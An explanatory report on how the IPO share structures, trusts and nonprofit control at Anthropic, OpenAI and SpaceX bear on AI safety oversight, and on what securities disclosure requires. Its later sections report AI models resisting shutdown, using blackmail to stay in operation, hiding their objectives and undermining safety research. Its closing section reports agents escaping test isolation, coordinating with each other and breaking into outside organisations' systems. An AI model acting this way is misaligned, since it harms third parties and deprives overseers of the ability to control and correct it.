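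A consent rule would matter a great deal, because three of the seven directors cannot outvote the other four. The rule would not give the founders a majority, but it might let them keep the trust from forming one against them. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee in question.

She can do so because Anthropic, like SpaceX, uses the controlled-company exemption for its nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic bases the exemption on the trust's right to elect most of the board, not on the founders' 50.1%, and uses it to give a founder a say over nominations.

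Even if its four seats are secure, the trust has less power while one is empty. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three trust directors and three others. Under the pre-listing charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could carry a vote against all three of the trust's directors while the seat stayed empty.

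The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei as chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, replacing any who refused, and those directors would need a majority of the board. If the trust filled all four seats with people of its choice, they could dismiss him without any founder's vote. If the directors split three to three, the motion would fail for lack of a majority, even though Amodei probably could not break a tie about his own job.

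Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee. SpaceX planned no such committee at its IPO. Both members have experience in running large organisations but no background in AI research, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what a dangerous result in a model test meant.

### The trustees

The idea behind the trust dates from 2023, when Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation. That status gives its directors what Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "legal latitude" to weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, but this helps little if shareholders can replace any director who uses it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the special share class as the main innovation, a supplement to the benefit corporation that commits the company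 to safety while still allowing investors a profit.

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. Two of the four trustees had served for less than five months when the public first read about their powers.

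Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in loops. Neither the founders nor other shareholders can therefore vote a trustee out in the ordinary way, unless unpublished rules give them a role. A body that picks its own members can stay independent for a long time, but it can also keep repeating an early mistake about what kind of people it needs.

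Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic says the trustees should bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the current four are weaker in AI safety than in the other three areas. A trustee who is an accomplished physicist can learn AI safety, but he would learn it largely from the company he is supposed to check.

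The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's registration statement, as reported by Popular AI. Its trustees advise the board and the company's leaders, but their formal power is in choosing directors. The pre-listing charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trust could then ask its directors to stop the transaction, and replace them if they refused.

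The trust's appointments give little indication of how it would act in a dispute. When it put Hastings on the board in May 2025, Daniela Amodei called him an ideal addition, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). An appointment that management welcomes could equally come from an independent trust that happened to agree or from one that avoids conflict.

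### Can shareholders override the trust?

The most persistent doubt about the trust, whether it can act against shareholders' wishes, predates the IPO. Anthropic had said that "failsafe" provisions let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If investors could abolish the trust on undisclosed terms, trustees might avoid any decision that would provoke them to try.

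*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from AI Lab Watch, examines an earlier version of the company's charter, obtained from the State of Delaware. Under that version, changing the articles on the trust required a set level of shareholder support and the votes of at least 75% of the board, which means six directors on a full board of seven. With four of the seven chosen by the trust, at least three of the trust's directors would have had to vote for the change.

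The charter in force just before the listing did not let shareholders override the trust either, according to loops. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. He concluded that any means of abolishing the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, the private contract that governs it. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which may restrict how the trust chooses directors, was public on 7 October. Rijo counts 33 exhibits to the October registration statement, and readers can check their index on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, to see whether Anthropic has since disclosed either agreement.

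Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of shares for employees that votes only on specified protections. Employees would also decide conflicts between the founders and the trustees, and those who had pledged the most to charity would have the most influence. They may care more than most about the mission, but they also work for the founders.

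An 85% threshold for overruling the trust circulated before the listing. Its effect would depend on which votes count towards it. If it referred to all votes on general matters, the co-founders would start with about 56.5% and need another 28.5 points, or about two-thirds of the Class A votes held by everyone else. That would be difficult if the trustees objected publicly. If the threshold applied to employees' Class E votes alongside the Class F share, the founders could overrule the trust without any outside shareholder's support.

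Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share or someone else obtaining it. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose. This protects the wording of the mission but not the independence of the people who interpret it.

### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has a sunset clause that depends on how many founders remain in Founder LLC instead of on a date. According to Lichtenberg, the share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days in a row, so five would have to leave. The Class E shares end at the same time. One version of the terms adds a 450-day transition between the 90 days and the redemption of the two classes. Lichtenberg doesn't mention this transition, and it needs checking in the charter.

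This sunset is more than SpaceX offers, but much weaker than the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors wants. All seven co-founders have stayed for more than five years, and three of them could stay for decades. The strength of the sunset also depends on what ends a founder's membership in Founder LLC. If co-founders could leave the company and remain members, they might still control the Class F share after losing the knowledge of the business that justifies it. Mowshowitz expects the sunset to come well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates AI far beyond human ability, so he thinks the founders will hold control through the period that matters most.

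After the sunset, the Class A shareholders decide general matters. The board then splits into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer with a majority of the votes had to win at least two annual elections to control the board. Delaware law also allows shareholders to remove a director on a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise.

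The Class T share has no expiry date. A buyer who won every election open to Class A shareholders would still face a board majority chosen by the trust. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That makes the trustees' habits important long before then, because trustees who had deferred to the founders for years would suddenly have to supervise managers with neither the founders' authority nor their votes.

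### Do the two bodies check each other?

On paper, the trust and the founders can each block a merger, a sale of the company or a charter change, because a board majority loyal to the trust could refuse to propose it and Founder LLC could vote it down. The trust ought to have more power over the running of the business, because the board appoints the chief executive and the founders' 50.1% does not let them remove the trust's directors.

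The founders' share may even protect the trust. If a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust, then without Class F, investment funds could buy shares on the open market after an IPO and eventually vote together to change it. With Class F, everyone else combined has at most 49.9% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot reach a supermajority against the founders.

The same arithmetic supports the opposite reading. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. To defeat the trust, they had to win over other shareholders. Now they have a guaranteed majority on general matters and, if Mowshowitz is right, need only their own employees' support to defeat it. They also decide all the elections that the trust does not, and one of them helps to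 choose nominees. The trust keeps its formal right to elect a majority of the board, but it faces much better organised opposition.

Anthropic acknowledges that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual co-founders may each differ from those of other shareholders. It has said less about what happens when their interests differ from one another's. The structure works well against investors who want faster growth at the expense of safety. It works less well if the founders are the ones pushing for speed, because public shareholders cannot help the trust resist them, and the employees who might do so report to the founders. The outcome would then depend on whether the trust had filled its fourth seat, and with whom.

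## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit foundation ahead of a listing

Unlike SpaceX and Anthropic, OpenAI has not yet published the terms on which it would list, but the outline of its control structure is known. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company that would sell the shares, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only some of Anthropic's directors. The Foundation shares almost all of its directors with the company and, unlike the trust, has a very large financial stake.

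### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

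The revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the business became OpenAI Group PBC, and OpenAI removed the profit caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the owners at that date as the Foundation with 26%, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors with 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

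In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, estimates that this reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. The estimate assumes that all the money bought new shares, which would reduce each earlier owner's percentage by about a seventh. The Foundation's true percentage would be lower if OpenAI has issued other shares since October 2025, such as stock for employees.

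The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price has risen, the more shares it receives. Not For Private Gain objects in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public may need caution. However, any gain would go to the Foundation, which is a charity, and not to its directors.

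### Appointing directors and removing them

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board comes from Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they have almost no votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the wording on removal omits "sole".

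The omission matters because other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter lets them do so by a two-thirds vote, for up to one-third of the board in any twelve months. Suppose each share has one vote and the Foundation, with a fraction s of the votes, opposes a removal. The removal then needs the support of (2/3)/(1 − s) of the other shareholders' votes. This threshold was 90% when the Foundation had 26% and is 86% at 22.3%. It would fall to about 84% if OpenAI sold the public new shares amounting to 8% of the company.

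Microsoft could block a removal by siding with the Foundation. If it bought nothing in March, it now has about 23%, which leaves shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation with about 55%, well short of the two-thirds needed. Even a successful removal would achieve little by itself, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

A bigger weakness is that nearly the same people run both organisations. The Foundation had ten directors in September 2026, and nine of them, including Sam Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. As Foundation directors, they therefore decide whether to keep themselves on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's board as largely deferring to Altman. Not For Private Gain points out that if the board's members are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint directors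 mostly protects them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments made to Delaware, which largely match those made to California. An IPO would not cancel the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing. A San Francisco court can enforce it.

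| Condition | If OpenAI lists |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors while it holds Class N stock | Stands, unless the Foundation gives up the stock or agrees to weaker rights |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Stands in law, but the share price strains it. Dropping it would take a new agreement |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model | Stands if the contract behind it survives. The cost of a delay becomes more visible |
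| At least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board | Stands, but the overlapping directors face more conflict between their two roles |
| The company's board has an independent majority and independent audit, pay and nominating committees | Stands, and prevents OpenAI from using the controlled-company exemption in full |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Stands. An ordinary share sale would not trigger it |

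The condition on safety decisions goes further than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty, because the charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' returns at all when making those decisions. Directors could not take into account a shareholder's complaint that a safety delay had cost billions.

But OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count as safety and security. Releasing a model surely counts, but cutting a research budget or promising investors a launch date might not, although either could make it much harder to delay a release later. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not clearly covering lobbying. Once the shares trade, directors will have more reason to interpret the rule narrowly.

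The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The committee's approval right comes from an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the contract would survive an IPO.

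Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers the critic Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter did not explain how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so they are weak evidence of what the committee would do with billions of dollars at stake.

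The committee also depends heavily on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. Its power to halt a release is of little use against problems that arise during training.

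Under the condition on board overlap, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not done so by early September, and the two directors who joined in July sit on both boards. Even if OpenAI met the deadline, a large majority of directors would still sit on both. After an IPO, these directors would have duties to a charity whose beneficiary is humanity and to a company with public shareholders.

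A listing might make OpenAI's board committees more independent. OpenAI would meet Nasdaq's definition of a controlled company, but its promise to the attorneys general bars it from using the exemptions that SpaceX and Anthropic use. The promise lets the company's own board decide which directors are independent. Stock exchanges set some fixed limits on business ties, so they could disqualify a director whom OpenAI's board would accept. Not For Private Gain counts six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

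The notice rule gives California time to react to a change but no veto. The attorney general would have to go to court to stop it, and both states reserved the right to do so, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Delaware also gets notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which probably covers a new share structure for an IPO even if California's narrower list does not.

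### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board has tried to use its full power once, in November 2023. It then had six members: the co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Non-profit motives*, written within days of the crisis, explains that a majority could add or remove directors and that the board answered only to itself. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

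Nobody had the votes to overrule the four directors who dismissed Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors considered suing. Altman was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. The episode also led to the effort to restructure the company, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

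The board could not make Altman's dismissal last, because OpenAI's value lay largely in employees who were free to leave. This is a single case, and the directors explained their decision poorly, so a better-prepared board might have prevailed. Still, the Foundation's present rights would not solve the problem. It could replace the company's directors in a day, and the new directors could dismiss Altman, but they would still need enough of the staff to stay.

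In such a dispute, a listing could either weaken or strengthen employees' support for the chief executive. In 2023, many employees were waiting for a planned sale of their shares, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees who can sell their shares at any time depend less on one chief executive to turn their stock into cash. But with a public share price, they would also see within minutes how much the dismissal had cost them.

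### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its early donors, sued Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded. The case went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. The main danger to a listing was that the court might order OpenAI to undo its restructuring, because few investors would want shares in a company that might have to give its business back to a charity.

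The trial had not undone the restructuring by September. The Foundation still held its Class N stock, and OpenAI Group had not amended its charter since the recapitalisation, according to Not For Private Gain. The judgment and any appeal need checking on the court's docket (case number 4:24-cv-04722), because a prospectus would have to describe any claim that could still threaten the structure. The trial also produced Kolter's account of the committee's delays. In the same proceedings, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is odd if the nonprofit is supposed to have the final say on safety.

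### What a public filing would settle

The filing would show whether Altman or anyone else receives supervoting shares. The California Attorney General's agreement does not prohibit them. OpenAI Group generally needs the Foundation's written approval to issue shares that vote on the election of directors. An exception covers Class B common stock issued in an acquisition, but not Class B stock sold to the public for cash. Shares with extra votes only on other matters, such as mergers, might not need this approval as long as they did not damage the Foundation's Class N rights.

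The rule also refers to electing directors but not to removing them, so Altman could perhaps receive enough votes to block any removal by shareholders without having a formal say in appointments. Where the Foundation's approval was needed, Altman's fellow directors would have to give it, even if he recused himself.

The Foundation's right to appoint the board depends on holding Class N stock, so it would keep the right even if dilution reduced its stake to 5% of the company. It is more likely to lose the right by agreement. For example, large investors might offer a better price if the Foundation accepted an expiry date, and the Foundation's directors could consent after giving California 21 days' notice. The listing charter will show whether they have consented.

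It is also unclear whether Microsoft could decide a contested removal. Its stake seems large enough, but its shares may carry different voting rights, or it may have agreed to limits on how it votes them. Any voting agreement would probably be an exhibit to the registration statement.

OpenAI reportedly proposed in July 2026 that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain noted that by September OpenAI had not said whether its own 5% would consist of new or existing shares. New shares would reduce the Foundation's stake from 22.3% to about 21.2%. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, its stake would fall to 17.3% and other investors' stakes would not change. If the talks had produced a stake of that size, OpenAI would have to disclose it in a prospectus, which would also show whether the government could vote the shares.

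### Why OpenAI is waiting

In June OpenAI said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" but did not name them. Its later explanations were more specific, but they changed. By the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had relayed reports that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman gave safety as the reason for the delay. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) counts three explanations for the same 2027 date (valuation, readiness and safety) but adds that the safety explanation could still be true.

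The valuation explanation is less convincing now that OpenAI is raising private money at $1.25 trillion, since the price Altman reportedly wanted in June no longer looks out of reach. The safety explanation came days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were moving too fast. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the fears deeply valid but wondered whether they were also easier to discuss than OpenAI's present concerns.

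After OpenAI's developer conference, Altman said he worried that Wall Street's short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, and insisted that OpenAI would not list until it was confident its AI was safe, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*. Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, stressed the company's sales to business customers and said he thinks it will be ready to list in 2027. The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI expects to be confident that its AI is safe within about a year.

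Altman's worry that Wall Street's expectations could affect safety decisions is surprising given what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. If those conditions worked as written, the expectations would have no effect, because the Foundation appoints the directors and they are barred from considering shareholders' finances in such decisions. Altman is one of those directors and evidently expects the pressure to influence them anyway. It could do so through employees who own stock or through OpenAI's need to keep raising money, both of which exist before an IPO.

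## Disclosure: what a listed developer must tell investors

OpenAI can keep the contract behind its safety committee's powers private because it has no public shareholders. SpaceX and Anthropic had to publish their charters, major contracts and executives' pay before selling shares to the public, and they must keep reporting for as long as they are listed. The legal test for most of what these reports must include is whether it matters to an investor. That covers much of what outsiders would like to know about an AI developer, but leaves out much of the harm to other people.

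### What goes into the registration statement

SEC rules require a registration statement to describe the company's business, risks and important lawsuits, and to include financial statements and management's explanation of the results. An independent accounting firm must audit the annual figures and usually reviews the interim figures less thoroughly. The company must also add any other fact needed to keep these disclosures from being misleading.

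Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure and the period. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from notes that convert into shares and from similar instruments. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, the amount it owed noteholders grew, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports an operating profit of $1.0 billion for the second quarter alone.

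A company must disclose related-party transactions, which are deals worth more than $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. Insiders include directors, executives, their close relatives and anyone who owns over 5% of a class of voting shares. The rule is meant for deals like the $20.2 billion of leases between SpaceX and Antonio Gracias's investment firm. Partners that hold only Anthropic's Class N shares may not count as insiders under the 5% test, because those shares have few voting rights. However, a company must still file its most important contracts, regardless of who signed them.

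The pay rules require a listed developer to disclose the pay, including perks, of its chief executive, finance chief and next three highest-paid executives. Fortune reported that Anthropic spent $2.75 million on Dario Amodei's security last year, more than four times his salary.

### Reports after the listing

A listed company files an annual report with audited accounts (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each one. Anthropic added third-quarter results to its registration statement on 2 November, so its first regular report should be the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

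Between these reports, a company must file a Form 8-K when certain events occur, usually within four business days. These events include major contracts outside the ordinary course of business, the arrival or departure of a director, a change of auditor, an amendment to the charter and, since 2023, a material cybersecurity incident. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust filled an empty seat on Anthropic's board, investors would learn of it within days. The list does not include dangerous test results or a model escaping its developer's control.

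US securities law imposes no general duty on companies to announce every important fact immediately. Nasdaq does require its listed companies to publish material information promptly, except in unusual circumstances. But it enforces this rule by halting trading or threatening to delist the company, and delisting a trillion-dollar company would hurt the investors the rule is meant to protect.

On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies file one half-yearly report in place of the three quarterly ones, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains that the new Form 10-S would require the same information as a quarterly report, for six months instead of three, and that each company would choose between the two schedules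 once a year by ticking a box.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues that companies and their investors should decide how often the companies report. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that professional bodies, including the CFA Institute, warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps. The Keep It Quarterly campaign says in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that more than 200,000 people sent comments, 99% of them opposed. In August, when the rule was still a proposal, the campaigners expected the SEC to go ahead anyway. The rule's present status needs checking.

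Most large companies would probably keep reporting every quarter. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* explains that investors expect quarterly reports and loan contracts often require them. Nasdaq also has its own quarterly reporting rule, which it would have to change.

Half-yearly reporting would matter more at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue rose by about 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 45% from the second to the third. Under the proposed system, investors would have seen this slowdown only in the annual report, where third-quarter revenue would be combined with the fourth quarter's.

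### What counts as material

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976). A TSC shareholder complained that a document asking shareholders to approve the company's takeover omitted important facts, including how much control the buyer already had. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, because it feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

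In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Court applied the same definition to the buying and selling of shares, and addressed events that may never happen. Basic Inc. had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price of the eventual takeover. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed and said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company.

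The simplest way to weigh an event's probability and magnitude is to multiply them. A 0.1% chance of losing a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or about 8 cents on an $83 share. That 0.1% is far below the 5% that accountants often start from when they judge whether an error in the accounts is material, although SEC staff warn against relying on any fixed percentage. But the Court did not require this calculation, and a reasonable investor might well want to hear about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything.

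*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity far higher, at between 10% and 25%. For the same $1.5 trillion company, that is an expected loss of $150 billion to $375 billion, which looks material under any interpretation.

But someone who is only deciding where to put their money can ignore the possibility of extinction, however likely it is. Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, and so would shares in every other company. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) makes the related complaint that materiality rules are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial, so a company ends up describing a danger to humanity as a danger to its business.

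With smaller disasters, harm to outsiders is material only to the extent that it reduces the company's value. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a model causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, here $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. If courts and regulators make the company pay for only 1% of the damage, its expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Weak liability law would therefore make the risk less material, even though the expected harm to society stays the same.

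### What the filings revealed

One company's disclosures can reveal another's business dealings. SpaceX's prospectus, published on 20 May 2026, before Anthropic had sent the SEC its own confidential draft, showed that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts the total at nearly $45 billion and reports that Anthropic confirmed the monthly figure. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is closer to $3.75 billion.

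The contract mattered to SpaceX's investors because $3.75 billion a quarter is about one and a half times the quarterly operating loss of its AI business. Anthropic had no say in whether SpaceX disclosed the contract. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 in which various companies named Anthropic.

Anthropic's warnings to investors are unusually long. They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages at SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the same section in Meta's IPO filing. Disclosure this long is close to the flood of information that the Court worried about in 1976. A long list of warnings also helps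 a company defend itself against lawsuits over misstatements.

Anthropic warned that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. International Business Times cites accounts that some models have already shown "self-preserving" behaviour. According to Nolan, Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned (pursuing the aims their developer intends) "may decline as a result".

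Another warning concerns Anthropic's dependence on Claude, which writes a large and growing part of the company's code and does more and more of its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect misalignment. It could also introduce flaws into later models that would be "difficult to detect or remediate" (quoted by CBS News).

National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without a cap. In an uninsured catastrophe,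 shareholders would bear the damages until the company's value was gone, and the victims would bear the rest, which the warning to investors does not address.

SpaceX had more ordinary AI products to warn about. A Hacker News commenter quotes a passage, apparently from its filing, in which the company says that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot Grok carry heightened risks, such as explicit content and misinformation.

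### What changed between the drafts

A company that files confidentially must publish all its drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Anthropic published seven versions, and a deal lawyer compared them for Legal 500. The first version did not include the Class F share that gives Anthropic's founders a majority of the general vote. Anthropic added it during the SEC's review.

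The lawyer attributes several other edits to SEC staff:

- Anthropic dropped a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history".
- It replaced run-rate revenue per employee, which projects recent sales over a full year, with revenue per employee over the previous twelve months.
- It added caveats to its run-rate revenue, including that the figure counts customers whom Anthropic later cuts off for breaking its usage policy.

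The lawyer inferred the staff's role from experience, because the staff's comment letters were not yet public. The SEC releases such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which is mid-December at the earliest for Anthropic. The first edit is also in doubt, because International Business Times quotes the adoption claim from the public filing. Anyone can settle the question by searching the versions on EDGAR.

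None of these edits concerns safety. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described the draft, which already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan found the same warning in the public version a month later. SEC review seems to have made Anthropic more careful about its sales figures without changing its account of the danger. This is unsurprising, because SEC staff are experts in accounting and securities law and have no means of checking a claim about a model.

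### Does Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound like a normal company while claiming a great mission.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as warning that highly capable AI could bring catastrophe on society, or even end it, "if not developed and deployed responsibly". The main clause is active, but the condition is passive and doesn't say who would be developing the systems. An investor could therefore read the sentence as a remark about careless competitors. Anthropic does add that there is "no assurance" its own efforts to reduce such risks will succeed.

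His complaint about alignment fits the text less well. Anthropic writes about "our AI models" when it warns of misaligned behaviour, and few ordinary companies tell investors that their product might blackmail someone or hide its objectives. But Anthropic usually presents the consequences as damage to the business. For example, it lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and harm to its reputation as the consequences if models develop too fast for adequate safety measures.

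Mowshowitz's claim about what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety is better supported. The Straits Times reports that the company told investors the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. He also reads the filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

A better criticism may be that the widely quoted warnings contain no probabilities. Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization", but investors need a rough number to weigh probability against magnitude. Amodei has given one in public, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has estimated the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%. Securities law does not require companies to quantify their risks, and their lawyers have good reason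 to advise against it.

### The agents that broke into other organisations' systems

Two sets of incidents in 2026 are a good test of these duties. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the AI evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Neither developer was listed at the time, so neither had to file a Form 8-K.

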